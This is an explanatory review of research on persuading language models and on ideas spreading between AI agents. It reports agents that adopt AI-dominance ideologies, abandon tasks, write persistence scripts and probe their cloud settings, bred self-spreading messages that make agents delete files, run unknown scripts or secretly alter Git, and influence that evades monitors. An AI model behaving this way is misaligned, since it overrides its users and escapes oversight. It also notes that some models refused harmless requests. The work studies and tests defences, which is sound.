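The five techniques come from research on persuading people. According to Geng and colleagues, empathy has produced some of the largest effects in people, at least on policies that affect vulnerable groups, whereas facts changed GPT-5's beliefs most. *Belief Cascades* cites Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), who found that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, but losing an argument affects a model only until its context ends, unless something saves the text. Geng and colleagues measured beliefs only right after each activity.

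### Reading whole books

To test the effect of reading without debate, Geng and colleagues gave each model one of 14 political texts, up to 80,000 words long, and asked it to summarise the parts that captured the spirit of the work. Seven were conservative or classed as conservative, including Machiavelli's *The Prince*, Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind* and the policy programme *Mandate for Leadership 2025*. Seven were progressive, including works by Karl Marx and John Rawls and a speech by Bernie Sanders. The model took a side on 51 political questions, such as gun control and rent control, before and after this task.

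Overall, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers after reading, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 18.4%, GPT-5 13.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 13.0%. GPT-5's results for the individual books average 10.4%, and the paper does not explain the difference. Results differed greatly between the two kinds of book. The next table averages the results for the individual books. The rating columns show how many points, on a 0-to-100 scale, a model moved away from the side it first took.

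| Model | Answers changed, conservative | Answers changed, progressive | Rating, conservative | Rating, progressive | Actions changed, conservative | Actions changed, progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.1% | 5.6% | 6.1 | −0.5 | 11.8% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.5% | 9.3% | 13.6 | 2.1 | 22.5% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.4% | 10.6% | 6.2 | 2.1 | 30.0% | 25.7% |
| Grok 4 | 34.2% | 20.2% | 37.4 | −0.2 | 48.1% | 16.9% |

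The progressive books are a rough substitute for the missing control. They didn't change Grok 4's average rating, yet a fifth of its answers changed sides, so a good part of that switching may be random. But Grok answered the same questions both times, so chance can't explain why its ratings moved 37 points after the conservative books. The content of the books clearly mattered. The models leaned progressive to begin with, which left them more room to move in the conservative direction.

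For Gemini, the two kinds of book changed almost equal shares of actions, so most of its 30% is probably noise too. Some of the noise may come from the action test. In one scenario, the model works at a border checkpoint and has to decide whether to admit a French business traveller whose documents are missing. It denied entry, and the judge counted this as support for stricter immigration controls, though an official with no opinion on immigration might well have done the same.

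Models changed fewer answers after researching the books on the web than after reading them. After research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its answers and Grok 4 changed 10.8%. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the research agents collecting short excerpts and summaries, partly for copyright reasons. An agent that finds a tract through a search tool may therefore read much less of it than one that opens the file. But GPT-5 changed 9.9% of its actions after research, about as many as after reading, which again suggests that some changes in actions are due to random variation.

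### How much text it takes

To test whether reading more of a text has a greater effect, Geng and colleagues had models read 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens from each of two conservative and two progressive texts. With *Mandate for Leadership* and *The Conservative Mind*, longer reading generally changed more answers, and the share was still rising at 80,000 tokens. With the progressive texts, by Jürgen Habermas and Amartya Sen, answers changed early or hardly at all, and further reading made little difference. The longer passages contained more arguments as well as more words, so the test can't show which of the two matters.

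The researchers then looked for the sentences that caused the model to change sides. For each of ten political questions, they used a measure of similarity in meaning to find the most relevant sentences in three conservative texts, then either blanked them out or showed the model only those sentences. Grok 4 changed sides in 90% of cases with the full texts, and in 90% with the 200 most relevant sentences blanked out. It changed sides in 76.7% of cases when shown only the ten most relevant sentences, and in 90% when shown only the 50 most relevant.

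Geng and colleagues conclude that the shifts come from the overall framing of a text and not from specific information in it. Grok's results also fit another explanation. Grok may have identified the book's politics from either part alone and answered to match, without needing the rest of the argument. If ten sentences have most of the effect of a book, someone who wants to change a model's answers has little need to write a whole book. But each of these percentages rests on only 30 pairings of a text and a question, and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed so few answers in any condition that its results can't help decide between the explanations.

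Other experiments give mixed results on length. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) raised the limit on how much a persuading model could write to another model. Longer texts persuaded more, especially on questions with a correct answer, though according to the paper a very long text can dilute the effect. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), model advocates argued legal cases before 20 model judges. In one analysis, the number of arguments significantly affected the advocate's success with 12 of the judges. In another, the effect was significant for only eight, and its direction varied among them. Using several types of argument made a significant difference with three judges.

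None of these tests keeps the argument fixed while changing its length. Researchers could test this by writing one argument at 500, 5,000 and 50,000 words with the same premises and evidence, and padding a neutral text to the same lengths for comparison. If the longest version persuaded more, models would be responding to length. That would matter a great deal because long text is easy to produce.

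### One persuader or two

An agent in a shared workspace may read a one-sided tract alone or along with replies to it. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* compares these two situations in simulated social networks of 18 to 42 agents. One version had a single persuader arguing for a policy statement, and the other added a second persuader arguing against it. The researchers ran each version twice for every combination of five networks, four models and 55 statements, for a total of 4,400 runs of ten rounds each. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now well behind the best available.

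After each round, the researchers measured every agent's belief with their seven-option score, which runs from 0 to 1. They also measured each model's prior, meaning its view of the statement with no network, no assigned opinion and nothing else to read.

A lone persuader generally pulled the group away from the prior and towards its side. In the four sparser networks, roughly 70% to 80% of agents moved at least 0.10 towards it, compared with 22% to 52% in the densest network, where its posts competed with more posts from other agents. With two persuaders, the average belief ended close to the prior, but individual agents still moved. In the GPT-4o runs, most agents swung back and forth, and the share that ended up opposed to the statement rose from 4.5% to 25.5%.

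This supports part of the view that models agree because they are alike. When an agent can read both sides, its training seems to determine much of the position it ends up with. It also suggests that putting a rebuttal next to a one-sided tract is an easy way to defend against it, at least where the model already leans the way its developer would want.

The persuasion may be shallower than these movements suggest. The researchers assigned each agent an opinion based on its position in the network, described that opinion in its prompt, and then rewrote the description to match the agent's latest measured belief. An agent that moved was therefore partly dropping an assigned role, and was then prompted to keep the new one. The persuaders' posts were also still in the agents' context when they answered. Only 0.18% of the agents' messages stated a reversal, so anyone monitoring only those messages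 would have missed most of the movement.

The researchers also estimated how much each post mattered. They fitted a regression, which is an equation that predicts an agent's change in belief in a round from the number of posts it saw from each persuader:

Δb = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …,

where x₁ and x₂ count the posts, and β₁ and β₂ give the change that goes with one more of each. With two persuaders, each post in favour went with a rise of 0.0025 to 0.0055, and each post against with a fall of 0.0037 to 0.0069. Over some 50 posts from each side, this adds up to a fifth to a third of the scale.

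These are associations because nobody assigned the posts at random. Agents could follow, repost and comment, so an agent already moving towards one persuader's position might then have seen more of its posts. The associations kept the same direction when the researchers controlled for the agent, the round, the network, the topic and the agent's previous belief, which makes this explanation less likely without ruling it out. Randomly hiding some posts from some agents would settle whether seeing the posts changed the agents' beliefs.

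With one persuader, the estimated effect of an extra post was close to zero for every model, even though the groups' positions shifted. The first few posts may have caused the whole shift, or it may have come from something that every agent shared, such as the prompt.

A smaller test gives better evidence of cause. The researchers reversed the opening statement and kept the network and agents the same, testing four statements and two models in 32 runs. With two persuaders, the average movement changed direction for both models. With one persuader, it changed direction for GPT-4.1 but only shrank for GPT-4o, from +0.056 to +0.008. Since the researchers changed only the opening statement, it must have caused most of the difference, though 32 runs are very few.

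### True posts and false conclusions

A model can also reach a false belief by reading only true statements. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) used 1,090 rumours from six news events discussed on Twitter. For each rumour, an automated system selected and arranged true posts that hinted at it without establishing it. A model first read the posts and reported what it thought had happened. The researchers then showed the model the rumour and asked whether the posts supported it.

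In one case, posts about the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet near the scene at the start and later reported his death. The model concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts did not give the order of the deaths. In another, a count of 13 people appeared near reports of hostages in a Sydney café, and the model took it for the number of hostages.

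Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. Letting five copies vote reduced this only slightly, to between 60% and 75% depending on the group of models, because all five had read the same posts and tended to draw the same unsupported conclusion. A separate model that reviewed the posts and the five reports still accepted 58% to 70%. Asking two small models to reason step by step increased acceptance. For GPT-4.1-mini, acceptance rose and then fell as the number of posts increased, though the content of the posts also varied.

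Hu and colleagues tested on six open models whether particular posts caused the acceptance. They found the post that most increased a model's belief when shown alone, then removed it from the full set. Removing it reversed a favourable verdict in 15.5% of 223 sets, compared with 4.8% when they removed another post at random. The same post had no consistent effect when they inserted it into ordinary news reports, so its influence depended on the surrounding story. All 223 sets had already succeeded against another model, so these results are weak evidence about typical attempts.

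The researchers also did not compare the acceptance rates with each model's view of the rumour before reading, so a model that already believed a rumour would count as accepting it. Some of the rumours were unverified and may have been true. Most of the models were small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and none dates from 2026.

Hu and colleagues also tested a defence, a monitoring program that checked whether any single post, if accurate, would establish the claim. It warned the model when a claim was heavily promoted but had no such post. The share of correct decisions rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. However, the models were also given the option of answering "uncertain", which counted as correct for every rumour, so this option may explain part of the gain. A true claim can also rest on several posts together, and the monitor found direct support for only 39% of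 the true claims in its main test.

### Who the model thinks wrote it

If models trusted one another's writing more than people's, machine-written tracts would have an advantage besides their low price. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested whether models judge a text differently depending on its stated author. Four models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author, and the others named a person, a person from a particular country, a language model, or one of the four models.

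Crediting a statement to a language model barely changed how much the models agreed with it. Compared with no label, agreement fell by 0.85 percentage points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34 for Grok 2, and rose by 0.60 for o3-mini. Crediting it to "a person" had similarly small effects. If anything, three of the four models agreed slightly less when a statement was credited to a language model than when it was credited to a person.

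The author's stated nationality mattered much more. DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was described as "a person" and at 0% when the author was "a person from China", reasoning that a Chinese person should not hold that view. In another case, it rated a similar statement at 50% when no author was named and at 0% when told that it had written the statement itself. Germani and Spitale think the models infer what the named author ought to believe and judge the text by that. A label such as "from an earlier instance of you" might therefore affect a model by suggesting whose role to play, even if the model places no special trust in machines, though they did not test that label.

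The experiment can't show whether models prefer machine-written text, because machines wrote all of it. Without labels, Mistral and o3-mini agreed slightly more with their own statements than with other models', but this may only be because a model tends to agree with the opinions it would write. The average rating without labels was above 90%, which left little room for any label to raise it. The ratings also measured only how much a model agreed with a statement, not whether reading it changed the model's opinion.

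The books in Geng and colleagues' study have the opposite limitation, since people wrote them all and the models had probably seen many of them in training. To compare human and machine authors fairly, researchers would need to have a person and a model write up the same argument at the same length, then swap the author labels on half of the copies. They could then tell whether an effect came from the writing itself or from the reputation of the author named on the label.

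### When changing one's mind is correct

Many people would object that much of what Geng and colleagues call a risk is good behavior, because a model ought to change its mind when it reads a good argument. They would add that an assistant would be useless if it ignored everything it read, and that a model shouldn't be expected to hold firm on a moral dilemma with no obvious answer.

How far a text should move a careful reader depends on how much more likely that text would be if its claim were true. In terms of odds,

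odds after reading = odds before × P(text | claim is true) / P(text | claim is false).

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. If a tract includes a record that would turn up three times as often if the claim were true as if it were false, the odds become 3 to 4, or about 43%. But if someone would have ordered the same tract for a few dollars whether or not the claim was true, the tract is equally likely to exist either way, and the reader should stay at 20%. Evidence inside the tract can still count if the reader checks it, but the tract's length and confident tone should not.

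To test whether models make this distinction, Hu and colleagues built small artificial worlds in which they knew every fact, so they could tell whether a set of posts established a claim. Three models accepted 96% to 100% of the established claims. Models should accept such claims, which is the point of the objection, but they also often accepted rumours that the posts only suggested. Individual posts shifted a model's belief in much the same pattern whether the evidence was valid or misleading, so a developer can't tell good persuasion from bad by measuring how much a text changes the model's belief.

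A fairer test of the objection would give one copy of a model a tract for a claim and another copy an equally good tract against it. If the copies weighed the evidence, they should end up fairly close together, because each would allow for the arguments it hadn't read. In *Belief Cascades*, agents that heard a single persuader moved towards its position, although they could have allowed for the opposing case. Those agents had assigned opinions and saw posts instead of tracts, so the result is suggestive at best.

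The objection is also weaker for aims than for facts. A developer wants a model to update its estimate of a drug's side effects, but doesn't want it to stop following an instruction because it can't answer the latest essay against that instruction. The experiments described here nearly all ask about policies, dilemmas and news events, where a change of answer harms nobody by itself. Geng and colleagues' harmful requests come closest to testing a misaligned aim, and there Claude often argued the other model towards refusing.

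## Whether an idea survives being passed from agent to agent

An idea that changes one model's answers spreads only if that model passes on enough of it for the next model to do the same. Security researchers had shown by 2024 that text could spread this way, with an AI "worm" that carried malicious prompts from one user's assistant to another's, for instance by email. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether agents also pass on beliefs and goals through ordinary conversation. They used a small team of agents that works together all day, and a long chain of agents that meet in pairs and then forget the meeting.

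### A team of six coding agents

The team's six agents shared a folder and a queue of programming tasks, and each ran for 30 turns. Five began with a plain description of the job. The sixth had a system prompt that described an ideology and urged it to win the others over. Its only tool was private messaging, so it could not write files itself. At the end, the researchers graded the other agents' memory files by the strict test described earlier.

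The researchers tested four ideologies. Two of them, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly harmless. The misaligned ones were the dominance of AI over people and the dominance of one country over the world, for which they averaged results for China, America and Germany. Since nobody could predict which wording would spread, they refined the prompts over several rounds, usually nine. In each round, an open model, Kimi K2.5, rewrote a pool of candidates, the researchers scored each in four trials, and the best went into the next round. They refined prompts for the harmless ideologies on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, but used only Gemini for the misaligned ones because every attempt on Haiku failed.

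The harmless ideologies spread on nearly every model. AI dominance spread on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. DeepSeek was the only model that never recorded concern for AI welfare in its memory, which the researchers attributed mainly to a lack of skill. An agent can therefore score low because it is bad at keeping notes, even if it did not reject the idea.

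Even a harmless ideology disrupted the agents' work. In one trial with Haiku, agents assigned to write a small software toolkit began designing programs to translate the clicks of sperm whales and planned to contact marine biologists, although none of the agents had email. In a trial with Gemini, agents that took up AI dominance abandoned their tasks, wrote manifestos into shared files and set up scripts to restore the text. One also probed the settings of the cloud computer it was running on. Such probing occurred in only one of 20 trials, but scripts meant to keep the ideology in place were much more common. Agents also often discussed converting or shutting out colleagues who had not joined, including agents that had started the day with no ideology.

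Adoption depended heavily on which agents could message each other. In the trials described so far, the first agent could message everyone. When it could reach only one colleague, who could then reach the other four, adoption was low because that colleague usually failed to convert anyone else. This may be partly because the prompts had been bred to spread when the first agent could message everyone. But it also suggests that much of the success in the earlier trials came from one persistent agent writing to everybody, rather than from converted agents passing the idea on.

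### A chain of agents that forget

In the chain, every agent had its own isolated computer with two files, an empty MEMORY.md and the personality file SOUL.md. The first agent's SOUL.md contained only the idea. Each new agent's SOUL.md started with OpenClaw's default text, which tells agents to be helpful and careful with a user's data. The two agents could exchange messages for ten turns each. The researchers then erased the conversation and kept the files, so an idea survived only if the new agent had written it down. A language model read the new agent's files and judged whether they would lead that agent to pass the idea on at its next meeting. If so, the agent became a carrier in the next conversation.

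If every carrier met several new agents, the number of conversations would soon become unmanageable, so the researchers fixed the number of meetings per hop and divided them among the newest carriers. Suppose there are 20 meetings per hop and ten of the new agents adopt the idea. Each of those ten then has two of the next 20 meetings. If eight of the agents they meet adopt the idea, the adoption rate at that hop is 40%.

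Prompts from the coding team did poorly under these conditions. AI dominance and German dominance did not reach even the first new agent, and the whale ideology lasted only a few hops. The other three continued for ten hops but barely changed what agents believed. To measure belief separately from spread, the researchers asked agents carrying an ideology questions that might bring it out and scored the answers from 0 to 2. In one example, a user planning to shut down some outdated AI agents asked for tips on a smooth migration, and an agent that had taken up AI welfare replied that it was the wrong mind to ask.

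The researchers then bred new prompts in the chain itself, scoring them on these answers as well as on spread. They also bred four messages that only demanded an action: creating a text file that advertised a cryptocurrency, altering the program Git so that it secretly marked every file the agents saved, deleting a user's files, and downloading and running a script from an unknown source. All four spread on both Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash. The rate fell a little at the second hop and then stayed roughly level through the fifth. Fewer agents carried out the script instruction exactly, because some inspected the script first. A message meant to make agents leak secrets never spread on Haiku but had some success on Gemini.

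### How the content fades while the spread continues

In some chains, the ideology scores fell from hop to hop while the share of agents that passed something on stayed the same. The researchers deliberately allowed for this by counting an agent as a carrier if its files would keep a message moving, regardless of what the message said by then.

Some ideas changed comically as agents passed them on. An argument for AI rights became a custom of treating the next agent as real, with no mention of rights. A doctrine of American dominance ended as a note that agents depend on the Linux system they run on. A doctrine of AI superiority blended with OpenClaw's default personality until the agent carrying it waited for people to tell it what to do.

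Papadopoulos and colleagues give two reasons why the idea changed as it was passed on. Agents, especially Haiku, often avoided overwriting the default SOUL.md, so they merged the idea with a text about being helpful. Each agent also retold the idea in its own words and tended to make it more agreeable. This counts somewhat against Mallen's argument that long-term aims have an advantage in spreading, because the aim was lost in these chains even though agents kept passing something on. An agent that had adopted the aim deeply might have taken more care to preserve it, but few of these agents seem to have done that.

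Breeding got around this problem by producing messages that have agents copy the text word for word. The researchers compare such a message to a quine, a computer program that prints its own source code. Gemini often agreed to replace its whole SOUL.md with the text, while Haiku tended to keep copies in separate files. The ideology in some of these messages stayed mostly intact over long chains, but many others that did well in the two-hop breeding tests lost it later. Exact copying also has a drawback for an attacker, since anyone who finds one copy can search for the others.

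Supposedly exact copying also introduces changes. The researchers ran the four action messages for 20 hops, keeping only SOUL.md between meetings so that they could compare a single file. All four were still spreading at the end. Two survived mostly unchanged, but the advertisement and the script message accumulated edits. The researchers then tested several of the final versions in 50 new meetings each, and some spread better than the originals. With 50 meetings, a measured rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the best of several versions will look good partly by luck. Still, the experiment shows how a message might get better at spreading without anyone deliberately selecting better versions, because versions that fail to spread drop out.

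An older experiment, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measures the direction of such changes more carefully. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a text written by a person, passed the output to a fresh copy of the model, and repeated this for 50 steps. They used 20 starting texts and six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and ran five chains for every combination. Depending on the chain, each copy had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write something inspired by it, or continue it.

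They scored each version for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, then fitted a straight line that predicts the final score y from the starting score x:

y = a + s·x.

If s is between 0 and 1, feeding the final text into another 50-step chain brings the score closer to a / (1 − s), whatever the starting score. That value is the attractor's position, and 1 − s is its strength. For example, if a is 400 and s is 0.2 for length in characters, the attractor is at 500 characters and its strength is 0.8. A text of 1,000 characters ends at 600 after 50 steps, a text of 100 characters ends at 420, and both approach 500 with more steps.

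Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor of this kind. Toxicity had the strongest attractor and fell quickly towards zero. Attraction was stronger in looser tasks, so it was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased one. That fits the chain experiments, where agents lost much of an idea when they retold it freely but little when they copied it. The attractors also support the view that models agree because they are alike, since many different starting texts moved towards what the model tended to write anyway.

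The fall in toxicity is less reassuring than it sounds, because the classifier detects rude and disrespectful language. A politely worded case for AI dominance would score near zero from the start and could stay there for 50 steps with its conclusion unchanged. The game also requires every copy to write a text for the next one, so it can show how content changes but not whether an agent with a choice would pass it on. Perez and colleagues also found that results after one step poorly predicted results after many. In one task, Mistral-7B looked less toxic than Llama3-8B after one step, but Llama3-8B was much less toxic after nine. A developer that tests only single replies could easily misjudge what a network of agents will eventually write.

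### How many meetings an idea needs

The earlier illustration of Mallen's argument used invented rates of adoption. The chain supplies measured ones. If a carrier converts each agent it meets with probability p and meets n agents that do not yet hold the idea, it produces n·p new carriers on average. The number of carriers tends to grow if n·p is greater than 1, which means

n > 1/p.

For the action messages, the success rate depended heavily on where the carrier kept the idea.

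| Carrier | Success per meeting | Meetings needed for growth |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, set up by the researchers | 61% | 1.6 |
| Later agent with the idea in SOUL.md | 55% | 1.8 |
| Later agent with the idea only in other files | 17% | 5.9 |

About 88% of later carriers had the idea in SOUL.md. If that share stays the same at each hop, the average success rate is about 50% and the threshold is two meetings.

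The gap between 55% and 17% arises mostly because far more carriers never raised the subject when the idea was outside SOUL.md. When carriers did try to spread the idea, 71% of attempts succeeded if it was in SOUL.md and about 53% if it was elsewhere. A developer could therefore slow the spread considerably by stopping agents from editing SOUL.md.

An idea above the threshold can still die out by chance. If each carrier has exactly two meetings and a 55% chance of success at each, it produces 1.1 new carriers on average, but it fails at both meetings 20% of the time. An idea that starts with one carrier then dies out in about two cases out of three. With three meetings per carrier, it dies out in about 15% of cases.

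n counts only meetings with agents that don't already have the idea, and only those that happen before someone cleans the carrier's files. If an owner resets an agent every week, n is the number of new agents it meets in a week. If half of all agents run on a model that never adopts the idea, the threshold doubles from 1.8 meetings to 3.6. A defender can use the same arithmetic to work out how many agents to protect. With five meetings per carrier and a success rate of 55%, each carrier passes the idea to 2.75 others on average, and the number of carriers stops growing once about 64% of agents are immune (1 − 1/2.75).

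These thresholds are low partly because the conditions favoured spread. The 55% is an average for messages that had survived many rounds of selection for success on the same models used in the test. The setting was also unusual, since each agent started out connected to one other agent and often had nothing else to do. The researchers add that their error bars take the previous hop's result as given, so results at later hops are less certain than the bars show.

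### Tasks, models and warnings

In further tests with the action messages, agents whose SOUL.md said only that it was not yet defined adopted the messages more readily than agents with the default text. Agents with a definite personality could still adopt them, and one playing a pirate installed the software and saved the message while staying in character. Giving agents coding tasks reduced spread because carriers woke up, found their project files and forgot to mention the idea, not because they were more sceptical. Distraction could fail as a defence if the idea were part of the task, such as a comment in shared code. Spread also fell substantially when agents were told that their contacts came through an agent network, because they trusted strangers less.

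A model's resistance to an ideology was a poor guide to its resistance to an action. In the coding team, GPT-5.4 was immune to the ideology of AI dominance, but the action messages spread through it about as well as through Haiku. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly refused them, but sometimes gave in when its SOUL.md was empty. Sonnet 4.6 refused even harmless messages that included instructions to pass them on, apparently because it treated self-copying instructions as wrong in themselves. All four authors had ties to Anthropic, as staff or through its fellowship programme, so an outside team should repeat the comparison between companies' models.

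The most effective defence was a short paragraph at the end of the default SOUL.md. It warned that some agents carry ideas that try to spread themselves, and told the agent to refuse if anyone asked it to do something and pass it on. With this warning, the action messages stopped spreading entirely. In many meetings, the warned agent also persuaded the carrier to rewrite its own SOUL.md, which removed the idea.

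The researchers then tried to breed messages that would get past the warning. Over 15 rounds on Haiku, they tested more than 150 messages and found none that spread beyond one hop. The best, a version of the cryptocurrency advertisement, converted the first agent it reached about 5% of the time. In a few other cases, the agent carried out the action but refused to pass the message on. Papadopoulos and colleagues explain that all their successful messages contained an explicit request to spread them, which is what the warning describes. Messages without a clear request died out because agents stopped mentioning them.

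The warning would probably be less effective against notes like those in Mallen's AI welfare example, because readers who come to share the concern may write more notes without being asked. The researchers also concede that a jailbreak might persuade an agent to ignore the warning along with the rest of its instructions.

Warnings could also make agents refuse legitimate requests to do something and pass it on, such as a manager's request to use the new test server and let the other agents know. Papadopoulos and colleagues did not measure how often warned agents refuse such requests. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues study the trade-off between security and collaboration, using simulated teams in which an attacker has taken over one member. A fair test of the warning would count completed tasks as well as blocked messages.

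### A simulated social network

Ideas spread easily in the chain, but Moltbook, where the agents were strangers, was not full of them. To find out why, the researchers ran the action messages on Clawstagram, their private imitation of Moltbook. A new agent browsed Clawstagram with the message as the latest post. If the agent saved the idea to its files, the researchers erased its context, moved the site forward two hours and let it post again. For the idea to keep spreading, that new post had to convert the next agent.

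Extensive breeding on Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash produced posts that could convert the first reader, but no repost converted a second. Even a harmless message that only asked agents to create a file saying they belonged to the network failed to spread past the first reader. Agents on a social site were more suspicious, and other posts competed for their attention. The reposts were also weaker than the originals. One agent turned a simple request to welcome newcomers into a meditation on its own existence, much like the other posts on the site.

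The researchers had some success only when they stopped relying on the agents' cooperation and changed the installation script to overwrite SOUL.md directly, as ordinary malware might. An agent with the overwritten file then wrote posts that got the next reader to run the script about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% of the time on GPT-5.4. The method did not work on Haiku. The researchers did not test a second hop, from that reader to another agent.

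A laboratory failure of this kind can't rule out spread on a large site, where one post may have thousands of readers. If 1,000 agents read each post, the number of carriers grows if each post converts more than one of them on average. Zero conversions in 100 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or 30 new carriers per post. The search of Moltbook's records makes such a rate unlikely, at least for the attempts it found, because the most prominent one stopped after a single hop despite a large audience.

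The experiments leave several kinds of spread untested. Kimi K2.5 wrote nearly all the messages and tended to ask explicitly for the idea to be spread, so a subtler idea that arose by itself might spread differently. The agents also had short histories. An agent with months of files might ignore one more document, or might trust a document more because it had been there so long. Most of the tests used only Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers chose because they were fast and relatively susceptible. The researchers conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited threat, and expect it to grow if agents become better at persuading one another.

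### Influence that no message mentions

A person reading the messages in these experiments could see what was spreading. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested whether a preference can also pass along a chain of agents that never mention it. They relied on an odd property of language models. If a system prompt tells the small model Qwen2.5-7B to love the number 613, the model becomes more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal, though the number has no obvious connection with lions.

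The researchers tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers and chose, for each of ten animals, the ten numbers that most raised that animal's probability. They told the first agent in a chain of six to love one of these numbers and to spread that love. The first agent talked to the second, the second talked to the third, and so on. The researchers then asked each agent 200 times for its favourite animal. They repeated the conversations 20 times per number and discarded those in which an agent mentioned the target animal, which were fewer than 1%.

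The experiment also included ten random numbers for comparison. This mattered because talking about any number could greatly change an agent's favourite animal. Compared with the random numbers, the chosen numbers made the first agent about 20 times as likely to name the lion, on average, and the sixth agent about twice as likely. The effect generally weakened along the chain. It was statistically detectable for nearly all the animals in each of the first three agents, but for only three of the ten in the sixth.

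The researchers also tested for a more worrying effect with 684 multiple-choice questions on topics about which people often hold false beliefs. They found ten numbers that raised the model's accuracy and ten that lowered it, then ran conversations in a chain of three agents. The table shows average accuracy after these conversations.

| Numbers used | First agent | Second agent | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
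| Ten that lowered accuracy | 70.8% | 73.2% | 73.8% |
| Ten that raised accuracy | 71.8% | 73.8% | 74.2% |

Without any conversation, the model scored 78.7%, so most of the loss came from having the conversation, whichever kind of number it was about. For the third agent, the choice of number made a statistically reliable but tiny difference of 0.4 percentage points, or about three questions out of 684. Getting three more trivia questions wrong is not the same as acquiring a misaligned aim. The first version of *Thought Virus* nevertheless had "viral misalignment" in its subtitle. The subtitle listed by the conference ICML mentions only subliminal biases.

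This kind of influence would be hard to filter, because a monitor looking for harmful content would find only agents chatting about a number. Rewording doesn't reliably remove it either, since it spread even though each agent wrote its own messages. But the link between 613 and lions is specific to one model. An agent running on a different model might pick up the enthusiasm for the number while its favourite animal stays the same. Weckbecker and colleagues tested only two small models and needed access to the first agent's system prompt, though they suspect that an ordinary message could have the same effect.

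### Testing whether models continue what they inherit

An agent may also pick up misaligned behaviour by taking over work that another agent began badly. This is closer to Mallen's scenario, because nobody has to engineer a message. In 2026, a researcher working with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, described on the forum LessWrong a way to test for this.

Testers already have a basic method. They generate a record of an agent at work and cut it off once the agent's misalignment is visible. They then give the record to another model as if it were that model's own history, and see whether the model continues the misbehaviour, corrects it or ignores it, and whether it tells anyone. A version built at the Institute uses histories in which an agent has been sabotaging research. It also checks whether the model's reasoning matches its actions and whether the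 model suspects it is being tested.

The proposal would extend this to other things that agents inherit, including memory files, shared code, messages from colleagues and web pages. It emphasizes the summaries that agents write when their context fills up. The next context begins with that summary, so the agent can mistake a wrong assumption in it for an established fact. According to the proposal, one agent in a cybersecurity test at the Institute kept its misaligned goals through several of these summaries. Counting how many summaries a misaligned goal survives would be much like counting hops in the chain.

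Preliminary results suggest that leading models sometimes continue misaligned work, but the proposal gives no rates. Realistic histories are hard to write, and models are getting better at detecting histories that someone else wrote. A model that detects this may behave better than it would in real use, so the test would underestimate misbehavior. A model that continues the misaligned work may also be role-playing the character in the history. To measure the history's effect, testers would need to give the same model a record of honest work on the same project and compare how often it misbehaves.

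Another question in the proposal is whether good behaviour spreads as easily as bad, so that an honest agent could correct a misaligned one. The warned agents in the chain sometimes corrected carriers, but those carriers had picked up their instructions from a file, and deleting the text was enough to correct them.

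## Whether published machine-written text changes later models

In the chain experiments, an agent's owner could remove an idea by deleting a file, but an owner can't delete a page on the open web. A later model can find that page through search right away, which affects only that session, or be trained on it months later, which changes the model's weights. Public arguments about propaganda and chatbots often confuse search with training, although nearly all the evidence about real propaganda comes from chatbots that can search.

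### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to feed text to chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites run from Moscow that publish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. A report in the AI Incident Database puts the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. Most of these have never had a human reader, according to Volný's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

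The count of 3.6 million comes from the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation. It found the sites so awkward for people to use that it suspected they existed mainly for machines to collect, and it named the tactic "LLM grooming". The Australian university UTS (2025) defines this as planting coordinated false claims on the open web to influence chatbots.

The network gathers its articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing its own, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). A German broadcaster found that 80% of the sources for the German version were Telegram channels. Studying the network therefore helps test whether mass publication can reach chatbots, but reveals little about whether machine-written text has any special influence on them.

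NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on the network's false claims and announced in March 2025 that 33% of their answers repeated those claims. All ten chatbots did so at least once, and seven cited specific Pravda articles, according to PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein*.

### Questions that nobody else has answered

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, another team reported a much lower figure a few weeks later. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared as sources in 34 answers (8%), and four of those answers used them to back a false claim.

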